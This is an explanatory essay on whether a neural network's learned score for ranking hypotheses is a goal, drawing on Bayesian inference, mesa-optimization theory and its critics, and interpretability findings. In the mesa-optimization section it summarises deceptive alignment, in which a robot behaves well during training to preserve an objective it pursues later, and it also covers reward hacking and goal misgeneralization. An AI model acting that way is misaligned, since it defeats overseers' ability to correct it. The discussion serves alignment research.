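# Whether a neural network's learned criterion for ranking hypotheses is a goal of the network

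## How a trained network can rank hypotheses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures its error with a formula called the training loss, and adjusts the weights little by little so that the loss falls. People choose the formula but not the procedure that the finished network follows on a new case, and researchers often have to work out that procedure afterwards.

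Many networks learn to predict or explain data, and one good way to do that is to compare several possible explanations. A network that does this must have some internal score for ranking them. It learns this score during training, without anyone specifying it. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is a goal of the network or only part of how it forms beliefs.

### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

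A hypothesis here is a candidate explanation of some data. Suppose a machine has stopped, and a technician assumes that the cause is exactly one of a blown fuse, a failed motor and a faulty sensor. Past repairs suggest probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. These are the priors, the probabilities before any evidence about this breakdown.

Then the operator mentions that the machine slowed for a few seconds before it stopped. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true: say 0.2 for the fuse, 0.6 for the motor and 0.4 for the sensor. (Likelihoods need not add up to one, since each belongs to a different supposition.) Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, which gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

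P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) / sum of the same product over all hypotheses

| Fault | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Motor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Sensor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The fuse is the commonest fault, but the motor now leads.

When there are no repair records to base the prior on, a popular choice is to favor simpler theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to state a theory, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one is far more probable.

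Some penalty on complexity arises even without such a prior. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives an example with sixteen symbols and a hidden rule that maps each symbol to another. The rule is either a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are 16 rotations and about 20 trillion arbitrary mappings. If the two classes start with even odds, two observations that fit a rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.995. The larger class assigns very little probability to the observed data because its probability is spread over so many possible rules.

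### What the loss settles and what it leaves open

A network could be trained to do the technician's job. Its training examples would be several thousand past breakdowns, each with the operator's report and the fault that mechanics eventually found. For each report, the network outputs a probability for every fault. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right fault, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

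On average, no set of answers achieves a lower loss than the true posterior. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) gives the general condition that if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true posterior minimizes it, then perfect convergence implies correct inference. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the matching result for networks that predict the next answer from a run of examples. The best possible network averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability.

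A network trained only to predict might come to rank hypotheses because predicting well can require inferring what produced the data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this point about language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argued that because a document stays coherent over many sentences, a model has to infer the hidden concept behind the text to predict the next word well.

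But perfect convergence is a strong condition, and the theorem covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so three things need to be distinguished. The training loss is a formula outside the network that the training process uses to change the weights. The internal criterion is the score the network uses to compare hypotheses while it runs. A goal, as a working definition, is a ranking of states of the world that the system's outputs are selected to satisfy. Training on the loss shapes the criterion but doesn't guarantee that it equals the posterior, and neither the loss nor the criterion is obviously a goal.

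The learned criterion can drift from the posterior. Suppose the network correctly multiplies prior by likelihood but then halves the result for every extra step in the explanation. A blown fuse explains the stop in one step. A worn bearing takes two, because the motor must then seize, and so does a dusty sensor, because the controller must then cut the power. The scores become 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17, so the network ranks the fuse first. Yet the expected loss on this case rises only from 1.04 to 1.09 (in natural logarithms). If such cases are rare in the records, or if short explanations in the records mostly happened to be right, training will do little to correct the error. The network then ranks hypotheses by a proxy that stands in for the posterior on familiar cases but departs from it on others.

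Favouring short explanations is not a defect in itself. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict sequences in which each symbol depended either on the one before it or on the three before it. Although the second kind of process can reproduce anything the first can, the trained network based its predictions on how often each symbol followed the one before it when a sequence came from the first kind. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes's rule, which trades fit against complexity in this way. The halving rule above is a proxy because it adds a second penalty to whatever the prior and likelihood already contain.

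Limited computing power also distorts the ranking. Bengio and colleagues observe that a network will underrate a theory whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, because it cannot determine how well the theory fits. For a large molecule, the network would rank the equations of quantum physics below the approximate rules of chemistry, although the equations are more accurate.

A more worrying source of drift is training on what people like to read. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true, and argues that language models learn to produce the lovely kind. This concern seems right for training on human ratings, but it fits plain next-word prediction less well, because there the loss rewards only a match with the text. Philosophers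 also disagree about how much explanatory appeal should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both the exact form of "inference to the best explanation" and its standing as a norm remain controversial.

The clearest evidence that the loss does not determine the criterion comes from an experiment by Dalal and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on two versions of the rotation problem. In the first, each symbol always stood for the same number. In the second, the symbols were randomly relabelled for every sequence, with a key at the start. Both versions had the same loss formula and the same correct posterior. The network's implied probability for "rotation" was off by 0.04 on average in the first version and by 0.92 in the second. The second network had learned to rule out symbols already used, but nothing about rotations. Making it 112 times larger barely helped.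 When the hidden rule instead swapped symbols in pairs, a pattern that a network can detect without arithmetic, the error fell to 0.003 even with relabelling.

General-purpose language models did much worse on the pairs problem, though Dalal and colleagues tested models that are now old and could measure their probabilities only roughly. GPT-4o was right 21% of the time when its answer was read from its next-word probabilities, but only 9% of the time, close to chance, when it reasoned step by step in writing. This result is only suggestive because the test used a single prompt wording, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's written account of its reasoning describes its internal criterion.

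### Comparing hypotheses, or skipping the comparison

So far the network has had an internal criterion to examine. Some networks may have none.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a network that does seem to compare candidate answers. Their task used twenty symbols and a hidden one-to-one mapping that changed with every sequence, so the network could not memorize it. The correct prediction spreads probability evenly over the symbols not yet used as answers. A small transformer matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits, while a network of similar size without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier parts of its input, was off by 1.85 bits. Inside the transformer, one component in the first layer set up a separate slot for each candidate, and later layers concentrated increasingly on the candidates that the evidence still allowed. Removing any one layer increased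 the error more than tenfold. This is a modest form of explicit comparison, because the slots stand for the twenty symbols rather than the vastly more numerous mappings, and the test applied to each candidate is closer to pass-or-fail than to a graded score.

The alternative is amortized inference. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to illustrate the problem it solves. The probability that grass is wet if it rains is easy to state. The probability that it rained, given wet grass, is harder, because one has to sum over snow, sprinklers and every other way for grass to get wet. An amortized network moves this work to training, when it learns to map evidence directly to an answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) defines the term by this shift, in which training uses most of the resources and inference on new data is then quick.

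A blog post by the researcher Beren, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization searches for the answer θ that scores best on a single case x. Amortized optimization searches during training for weights φ of a function f that make f(x) close to the right answer across a whole dataset. After training, the network only evaluates f(x).

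Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* that transformers produce posterior samples similar in quality to those from standard methods, which work through each dataset separately. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) reports that a trained network agreed closely with a standard sampler on models with more than 6,500 parameters, using a single, near-instant pass. The agreement typically held only when the number of groups was within the range seen in training, which is the usual weakness of a learned mapping.

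An amortized network for the workshop could map "slowed before stopping" directly to 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22, much as a schoolchild recalls that seven times eight is fifty-six. The output is a ranking, but the network need not have compared the motor with the fuse at any step. It may not even represent the fault itself. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) compared ordinary transformers with versions built to infer the hidden variable first and predict from it. Inferring the right variable brought no benefit in practice, and the paper's conjecture is that on hard tasks shortcuts bypass the variable altogether.

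The line between the two kinds is blurry. Beren notes that practical systems often combine them, and that training a network to give amortized answers might produce a direct search inside it, if searching is the best way to get the answers right. The network would then be a candidate mesa-optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines as a trained model that runs its own search guided by an internal objective.

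### The same arithmetic applied to repairs

Suppose the technician has time for one repair to the stopped machine before the shift ends. A running machine is worth 100, and the parts cost 2 for the fuse, 60 for the motor and 10 for the sensor. Each repair works only if it addresses the actual fault, so its chance of success is the posterior from the first table.

| Repair | Chance of success | Value if it works | Cost | Expected gain |
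|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace fuse | 0.28 | 100 | 2 | 26 |
| Replace motor | 0.50 | 100 | 60 | −10 |
| Replace sensor | 0.22 | 100 | 10 | 12 |

Repairing the most likely fault is the worst choice here. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) consider the longer version of the problem, in which repairs continue until the device works. They write that the main objective is to fix the device, "not just determine what is wrong", and show that, under simple assumptions, the expected cost is lowest when repairs are made in descending order of probability divided by cost. In this example, the order is fuse, sensor, motor, and the expected cost is about 39. Starting with the motor raises it to about 63.

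The two tables use similar arithmetic. Each multiplies probabilities by other numbers for a list of candidates and picks the largest result, and a network could in principle use the same internal machinery for both. But the candidates in the first table are explanations of a fault that has already happened, while those in the second are actions to take next. Choosing an explanation changes what the technician believes but not the fault itself, whereas somebody carries out the chosen action. The second table also needs a column for the worth of a running machine, which plays no part in ranking the explanations.

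On the working definition, the first kind of score does not seem to be a goal of the network that computes it, because it ranks explanations of the stop and not states that the machine might end up in. A small change in weighting can make this less clear. Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier trained on the ordinary logarithmic loss is not goal-directed, while one that artificially gives one class double weight does have a preference. Doubling the motor's weight in the first table raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.67. That might reflect a preference about outcomes, or it might be a plain error like the bonus for brevity, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. It also remains open whether a score that starts out ranking explanations could become a goal through the way people train the network or use its answers.

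The answer matters for designs such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities and have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system's safety depends on the difference between predicting agents and being an agent. If a learned ranking of hypotheses is already a goal, or easily becomes one, a system built only to understand the world might end up steering it.

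## How mesa-optimization theory and its critics classify the criterion

Most discussion of objectives that arise inside trained networks uses the vocabulary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues published in 2019. The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is the job that design or training fitted it for, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but it has no goal, because it runs no search of its own. The network that diagnoses stopped machines also has a purpose, because training adjusted it to give diagnoses with a low loss. Whether its score for ranking faults is also a goal depends on how one reads the paper's definition of an optimizer.

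### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" (of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar") for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion by which it selects between possible outputs. Hubinger, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that the paper defines it in a very mechanistic way. Whether a system counts as an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, regardless of how its behaviour looks from outside.

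A diagnosis network that scores the fuse, the motor and the sensor separately and reports the highest-scoring one does search, though only among three candidates. An amortized network does not, even if its answer always matches the first network's. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares the cases in between to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit search but probably runs no elaborate search in that second. A network might likewise compare explanations for unusual breakdowns and recall the answer for common ones.

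A forum comment, *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, considers an algorithm that takes five steps of gradient descent (the small error-reducing adjustments that training makes to weights) and then acts. The commenter wouldn't call this very search-like, because the five steps contribute very little optimization compared with whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. The 2019 paper measures optimization in bits, meaning the number of times a process halves the space of options. Picking one fault out of three takes about 1.6 bits, so by the commenter's standard the diagnosis network hardly searches at all, although the definition sets no minimum amount of search.

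A network that reports all three probabilities scores every candidate but selects none. Strictly, it isn't looking for elements that score high, so it falls outside the definition, even though it applies the same criterion as the network that names only the top fault.

A search over hypotheses can satisfy the clause about the search space, even though the definition's list of search spaces doesn't mention hypotheses. In diagnosis, the hypothesis is also the output, which is on the list. When the hypothesis stays hidden, as when a network infers a rule in order to predict the next symbol, it has to fall under "or similar", and the paper's own examples suggest that it does. Hubinger and his co-authors count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible network weights. A set of weights is a candidate account of the data, so the definition includes searches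 that rank explanations and never consider a plan.

The remaining requirement is that the objective be explicitly represented. If the network computes a number for each fault and later layers compare those numbers, the objective can be located in the network. If a preference for short explanations is instead spread over thousands of weights and no single quantity represents it, the case for explicit representation is much weaker. "Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be hard to judge whether a given model qualifies because so little is known about the inside of networks. Some critics would also require that the search can be redirected to a different objective.

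On a literal reading of the paper, if a network explicitly compares faults and picks one, its criterion for picking is a mesa-objective. The criterion is also a goal, since the paper uses "goal" for what a system optimizes for. This holds whether the criterion matches the posterior or has drifted from it.

### What the paper's dangers assume

This classification implies much less than the word "goal" suggests. The paper says that the optimizers of particular concern are those whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and the main dangers it describes require such an objective.

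One danger is pseudo-alignment, in which the mesa-objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not on all future data. The standard example is a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors would reveal which. The diagnosis network that favours short explanations fits this description well, because its bias shows up mainly when the cause is something like a worn bearing.

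But in the paper's harmful examples, robots change the world to get a higher score. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors scatters the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. Another, whose objective is to collect dust, empties a potted plant into its vacuum cleaner. The diagnosis network gets a higher score only by settling on a different explanation. Its bias toward brevity will lead the workshop to replace some fuses wrongly, which is a real failure, but the bias does not favour making machines break in simpler ways.

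The other danger is deceptive alignment, where a network performs well in training because doing so protects a different objective that it can pursue later. In the paper's toy example, a robot is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of five rounds as possible. Training can change that objective only after each of the first two rounds. If the robot goes straight to B, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

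This strategy makes sense only for a system that has an objective extending across changes to its weights, has some idea of what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. A pure predictor could learn what training selects for. The paper's example is a system that forecasts technology stocks and learns about its own situation from data on current AI. A ranker of faults lacks the long-range objective, because its criterion compares explanations of the current breakdown and assigns no value to which explanations it will favour next month. By the paper's reasoning, such a system always acts on its own criterion, even in training, where the loss can expose a mistake in that criterion.

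The paper also uses "objective" in two ways that can conflict. In discussing deception, Hubinger and his co-authors separate a network's objective from its "epistemic model", the part that represents how things are. They note that information about the training objective could end up in a prior over tasks without directly affecting the mesa-objective. A prior over faults seems to belong in the epistemic model too, yet the paper's definition of an optimizer makes the score that this prior helps determine an objective. The two usages rarely conflict for an agent with both beliefs and plans, but they give opposite answers for a network that only ranks hypotheses. For such a network, the usage from the discussion of deception is the better guide to what could go wrong.

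### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a reply published the same month, argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option in its search space, gets a score for each, and outputs one at the end. Trying an option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly one route, note the result and fly another. Each turn affects both how well it does and which turns remain possible, and an observer has to imagine the alternative paths to compare them with the one it took.

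Ranking hypotheses is selection in all of these respects. The diagnosis network can score the motor and the fuse in either order without changing the scores or the machine. The technician's repairs are control, because each repair changes the situation in which the next decision is made. Fitting a new fuse, for example, costs money and may get the machine running.

A thermostat is also a controller, of the simplest kind. It senses the temperature and adjusts it when it differs from the target, without comparing options. Real thermostats represent the target explicitly, but Demski points out that a more complicated device of this kind might not store its target in any one place, and that a plant is somewhat like this.

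A guided missile can carry a simple model of where its target is heading. Demski supposes that it computes its course from a formula, without being sure that actual missiles do. Such a missile has a model of the world and an objective represented in that model, but it does no search, so it has no goal in the 2019 sense.

A chess program combines selection and control. Playing is control because every move counts toward the game, but the program chooses each move by evaluating many possible moves, which is selection. Demski regards putting selection inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one, and accepts that such a program is clearly agent-like. But systems seem to become agent-like before they reach the stage of using selection inside a controller.

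The 2019 definition requires search, so it excludes the missile and includes the fault ranker, even though the missile is the one that steers something. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers this way because a system that searches can find plans that nobody built into it. That reason applies to a search over plans, but much less to a search over causes of a stoppage.

Demski has since linked the distinction to a remark that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm but optimizes over configurations of a network, not future histories of the world. A learned search over hypotheses resembles gradient descent in this respect. Some researchers object that a definition of "optimizer" fails to pick out the dangerous systems if it includes a network that merely searches for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². That network has an explicit objective and finds the square root of two,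 but they think worry is warranted only when the objective concerns consequences. Others reply that if the word applied only to systems that pursue consequences, gradient descent itself would not be an optimizer, which they consider absurd. Both seem right. "Optimizer" is a reasonable name for anything that searches by a score, as long as nobody infers from the name that the score is about the world.

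Demski distinguishes selection from control with two clusters of examples rather than a formal boundary, and some cases are hard to classify. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with fixed odds. Demski counts this as control because the gambler really wins or loses with each pull, though it resembles selection in that no pull changes the odds of a later one.

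One can also analyze a selection process from outside, as having one chance at a good result. Engineers do this when they measure how often a trained network errs on new cases. The diagnosis network gives a single answer and a technician acts on it, so the answer has effects even though its score includes no term for them. On this view, selection and control are two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, though Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the matter.

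### Containing an optimizer and being one

Even if a network runs a search guided by an explicit objective, the objective might belong to a part of the network and not to the network itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization* tries to rule this reading out by saying that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that implements an optimization process, not a subsystem or "subagent". Hubinger and his co-authors avoided the term "inner optimizer" because readers took it to mean that several optimizing parts might emerge inside one model.

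In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of part of their paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that predicting people involves reasoning about optimization, since people often act as optimizers. They add that a system capable of such reasoning can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. A commenter objected that training would in that case have produced a policy that contains an optimizer but is not one itself, because the policy decides when to use the optimization machinery to predict other agents and when to use it to make plans.

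Hubinger answered that the whole arrangement would be learned, and that a system whose search machinery is entirely internal can use it for any purpose. It could reuse optimization machinery for prediction, or prediction machinery for optimization. The commenter replied that this missed the point, which was about what the network as a whole is.

Suppose a second workshop network is trained to estimate how long a repair will take. It might do so by searching for the quickest order of steps and adding up the minutes. The search has an explicit objective, the fewest minutes, but training selected the network for accurate estimates. If the quickest order takes three hours, the network reports three hours and does nothing to shorten the job. The objective guides a component, and it would be strange to call it a goal of the network. Hubinger's reply is still relevant, because a small change would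 give the objective a larger role. If somebody retrained the network to recommend an order of work, the same search with the same objective would start to determine what happens in the workshop.

How little would have to change is open to question. Another commenter tested the claim about reuse by replacing "optimization" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't use that machinery to photosynthesize, and one that can reason abstractly about arithmetic may still need different machinery to do a particular sum. The commenter allowed that optimization might be more general than either. The repair estimator is a favourable case for Hubinger because it actually runs a search. A network that only knew facts about how mechanics plan their work would be closer to the photosynthesis example.

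*Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes a similar distinction for models that predict sequences. A predictor may output text about somebody pursuing a goal because such text is the likeliest continuation, so the output doesn't show that the model has learned to value that goal. The paper separates instrumental behaviour in the predicted sequence from instrumental behaviour that the model's own motives produce. Its proposal depends on being able to tell the two apart, which the paper says should be possible but treats as a question for experiments.

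The diagnosis network reports the fault that scores highest on its criterion, so in that sense the criterion belongs to the network itself. On the working definition, it isn't a goal only because it ranks explanations. The estimator's "fewest minutes" concerns events in the workshop, but it guides only a part of the network, and the larger process uses that part's result to produce a different kind of answer. Whether an objective guides the whole network is therefore a separate question from whether it concerns explanations or events.

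### Goals without internal search

Another group of critics would drop internal search as the test. Part of their reason is doubt that training produces much of it.

Hubinger and his co-authors expect search to appear when tasks are varied, and support this with a small model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N tasks, each of which needs its own solution. Building a network that can do x bits of search while it runs costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over the tasks, so each task receives

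(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that training can supply 1,000 bits of optimization, that it uses 10 of them for each bit of search the network learns to do, and that the network can do at most 20 bits of search on each task. With 5 tasks, each task gets 200 bits if training does all the optimization and 180 if the network searches as much as it can. With 100 tasks, the figures are 10 and 28, so search is much better.

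*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes a companion argument, that training will favour search because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact program. It argues that training favours short programs only weakly, and that search uses a lot of computation and memory, while modern networks have a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised other doubts in the comments on the blog version. He argued that search generalizes well only if the system can work out its options, their consequences and how good those consequences would be, and that a learned search might do badly at any of these. He also suggested that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance.

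A commenter answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, which a scrambling function then replaces with an unpredictable code. After ten turns, the first bit of the code decides the winner. Shah accepted the exception and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic". If Shah is broadly right, many networks that give good diagnoses will have no explicit criterion, and the 2019 definition will not apply to them.

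These critics propose examining how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations. They favour examples such as a small network trained in a game with chests and keys. The network runs no search, but it learns to head for the nearest key, which is effectively the same policy a system built to maximize keys would follow. Shah thinks it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems will be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but does expect networks whose abilities carry over to new situations while their objectives don't. Shah calls this goal misgeneralization, in which a network with robust capabilities pursues an undesired goal. Shah counts a network as capable of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning.

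Read literally, this could cover the diagnosis network with a bonus for brevity. A few hundred extra records of worn bearings would probably correct the network, so it has the capability, and until then it consistently favours short explanations. But saying that it "pursues" them then adds very little, because the description correctly predicts only which answers the network will give, not what it would do to a machine or a technician.

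Tom Everitt, who studies how incentives arise from objectives, questioned whether the difference between an internal objective and an apparent one matters. Treating a tree as if it were trying to catch as much sun as possible helps predict its behavior, whether or not anything in the tree represents sunlight. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and aims is justified when doing so yields good predictions. Everitt added that knowing a network's explicit objective isn't enough to predict its behavior if the network plans with a learned model of its surroundings and that model fails in a new place.

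One of the paper's co-authors replied that describing a system as an agent with an objective always fails in some cases, and that knowing about the system's internals at least helps to predict which ones. If an explicit objective depends on a learned model, one should expect trouble exactly where the model fails, so the mechanistic view predicts Everitt's case. The paper itself contains a stronger reply, which is that any object has an apparent objective, because one can always say that it optimizes for doing whatever it does. A bottle cap is then a perfect optimizer of behaving like a bottle cap, but this description is uninformative. Even so, the paper's writers concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about.

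Adam Shimi, who has collaborated with Hubinger, thinks that assuming internal search simplifies the analysis and allows fairly clean definitions. But Shimi also sympathizes with the critics and would like to see someone attempt a similar theory without the assumption. That might be hard if, as Shah expects, systems don't divide neatly into an objective and a set of capabilities. Shah gives people as an example. Someone who wants a family may come to prefer a life of public service, and it is unclear which single objective was at work throughout.

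Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argues that selecting networks by a reward doesn't by itself show that the resulting network pursues reward. Turner restated the argument in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. ("Reward hacking" is the exploitation of flaws in the way training scores a model's work.) The usual reply is that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world might do best in training by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward, so training could favour this policy. Turner's argument also applies to predictors, since a network with a low loss may not be aiming at a low loss but only applying a criterion that happened to produce one.

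Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how one wants the world to be instead of how one thinks it is. Ngo borrows from predictive processing, a theory of the mind on which beliefs chiefly predict observations and goals chiefly "predict" one's own actions. The proposal is an early sketch, and Ngo admits to not knowing what a world-model is. If the proposal is right, the format of the diagnosis network's score can't settle whether the score is a goal, because a goal could have the same format. The answer would depend on whether the network uses the score to represent how the machine is or how it should be, and a ranking of causes plainly represents how the machine is.

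A commenter on Ngo's post gave the decision transformer as an example that the 2019 definition handles badly. This network is trained to predict recorded play, for example in a video game. Its users set the outcome to "the player wins" and let it predict the player's next move. It plays decently without a reward function, search or a represented objective, and it may not even be able to report the probability of winning.

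*separating prediction from goal seeking* (2026) treats goals as preferences about how the world should be, and argues that mixing them into the search for truth harms both the search and the pursuit of the goals. It relies mostly on informal observation of people, including the writer, which is weak evidence about neural networks. But it assumes that judging what is likely can be separated from wanting something to happen, a distinction the literal 2019 definition doesn't make.

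### Who would call the criterion a goal

The table classifies the criterion of a network that explicitly compares possible faults and reports the most likely one. Except for the literal reading of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), the classifications are inferences from what each person has written about other systems.

| Position | Verdict on the criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition, read literally | Both an objective and a goal | The network searches by it, and "goal" means whatever a system optimizes for |
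| 2019 account of deception | Neither | It belongs with the epistemic model and doesn't extend across weight changes |
| Demski | Objective | It selects among explanations and controls nothing |
| Everitt | Goal, if calling it one predicts new answers | No internal objective is needed |
| Shah | Goal, if the network competently favours the wrong explanations in new settings | What matters is how behaviour generalizes |
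| Turner | Neither, on the evidence of training alone | Selection by a score doesn't show that the network pursues the score |
| Ngo | Neither | It represents how the machine is, not how it should be |
| Working definition used here | Objective | It guides the outputs but doesn't rank states of the world |

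## Two kinds of search found inside trained networks

The arguments of 2019 were mostly about hypothetical networks. Since then, researchers have examined the internals of real ones and found processes that look like search. Some of these networks predict sequences of numbers, and while reading a sequence they fit a small model to the numbers so far. Others play games and work out moves they haven't made yet. The sequence networks search for an explanation and the game networks search for an action, so comparing them can show whether the difference between the workshop's two tables also exists inside trained networks.

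### Fitting a rule to a sequence

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict artificial sequences. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turned each vector (a list of numbers) into the next, with a little random noise added. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the network had to infer the matrix from the part of the sequence it had already read.

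Each candidate matrix Φ is a hypothesis about what generates the sequence. The researchers' proposal is that the network improves its candidate by reducing an internal loss:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φs(t)‖²

Here s(t) is the item at position t. For every pair of neighbours seen so far, the formula squares the difference between the second item and Φ's prediction of it, then adds up the results. If the noise follows a bell curve, the Φ with the lowest loss makes the observed sequence most probable. Adding a small penalty for large entries in Φ gives the most probable Φ under a bell-shaped prior. So this criterion is close to the one given by Bayes's rule.

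The training loss is also a sum of squared prediction errors, but it covers many sequences, and training lowers it by changing the weights. The network lowers the internal loss for a single sequence by changing Φ alone. Φ exists only in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input.

When each vector has only one entry, Φ is a number, and the series 1, 2, 4 is enough to show the method. At Φ = 0, both predictions are 0 and the loss is ½(2² + 4²) = 10. The slope there is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so raising Φ lowers the loss. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves Φ to 0.1 × 10 = 1, where the loss is 2.5. Two more steps of the same size move Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75. The best fit is Φ = 2, because each number in the series is twice the one before.

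An attention layer can take the first of these steps without computing Φ explicitly. It compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how well they match. Suppose each position holds an item together with its predecessor, so that the layer has the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the current item is 4. The layer multiplies 4 by the first member of each pair, which gives matches of 4 and 8. It then weights the second members by these matches, 2×4 + 4×8 = 40, and scales the total by 0.1 to get 4, which is what Φ = 1 predicts for the item after 4. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that this works for vectors of any length, provided that the attention layer is linear, meaning that it omits the usual softmax step, which rescales the matches so that they sum to one.

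The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training also produces them. After the researchers trained a single linear layer to predict the next item, its weights had the pattern in the proof, and its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. A six-layer network was harder to interpret but still very regular. Each of its attention heads had 3,200 weights, yet a formula with 16 numbers per head reproduced the network's behaviour almost exactly.

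Deeper networks seem to learn a better method than repeated small steps. For the series 1, 2, 4, a single step of size 0.2 reaches the right answer, 2. But for 1, 3, 9, where the right answer is 3, the same step size overshoots to 6. Dividing the slope by the sum of the squares of the earlier items gives the right answer in one step for both series, since 10/5 = 2 and 30/10 = 3. With longer vectors, the division becomes a matrix inversion, which a network can approximate a little more closely with each layer. The researchers looked for this method by training probes, simple readouts that try to recover a given quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered both the next item and the rescaled current item, and did so more accurately in later layers and with longer sequences.

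The researchers then repeated the analysis on standard transformers, which use softmax and receive one item at a time instead of ready-made pairs. The first layer learned to copy the previous item into each position, which builds the pairs that the later layers need. In networks with three and seven attention layers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it does for three and seven steps of the improved algorithm. The match is stronger evidence because the researchers tuned that algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the network. It is still weaker evidence than the single-layer result, where one can read the algorithm directly from the weights.

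Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the trained networks on a task absent from their training, in which inputs alternate with labels: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. A hidden matrix turns each input into its label, and the network has to predict the label of the latest input. The predictions improved as examples accumulated but stayed worse than they could have been, because the network had learned to pair every item with the next one. It therefore fitted not only x₁ to y₁ but also y₁ to x₂, although the two are unrelated. Twenty examples give 20 genuine pairs and 19 spurious ones. Like the diagnosis network's bonus for brevity, the learned criterion suited the training data but led to errors elsewhere. Inserting a specially tuned separator between the examples improved the predictions considerably without any change to the weights.

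### When training produces this algorithm

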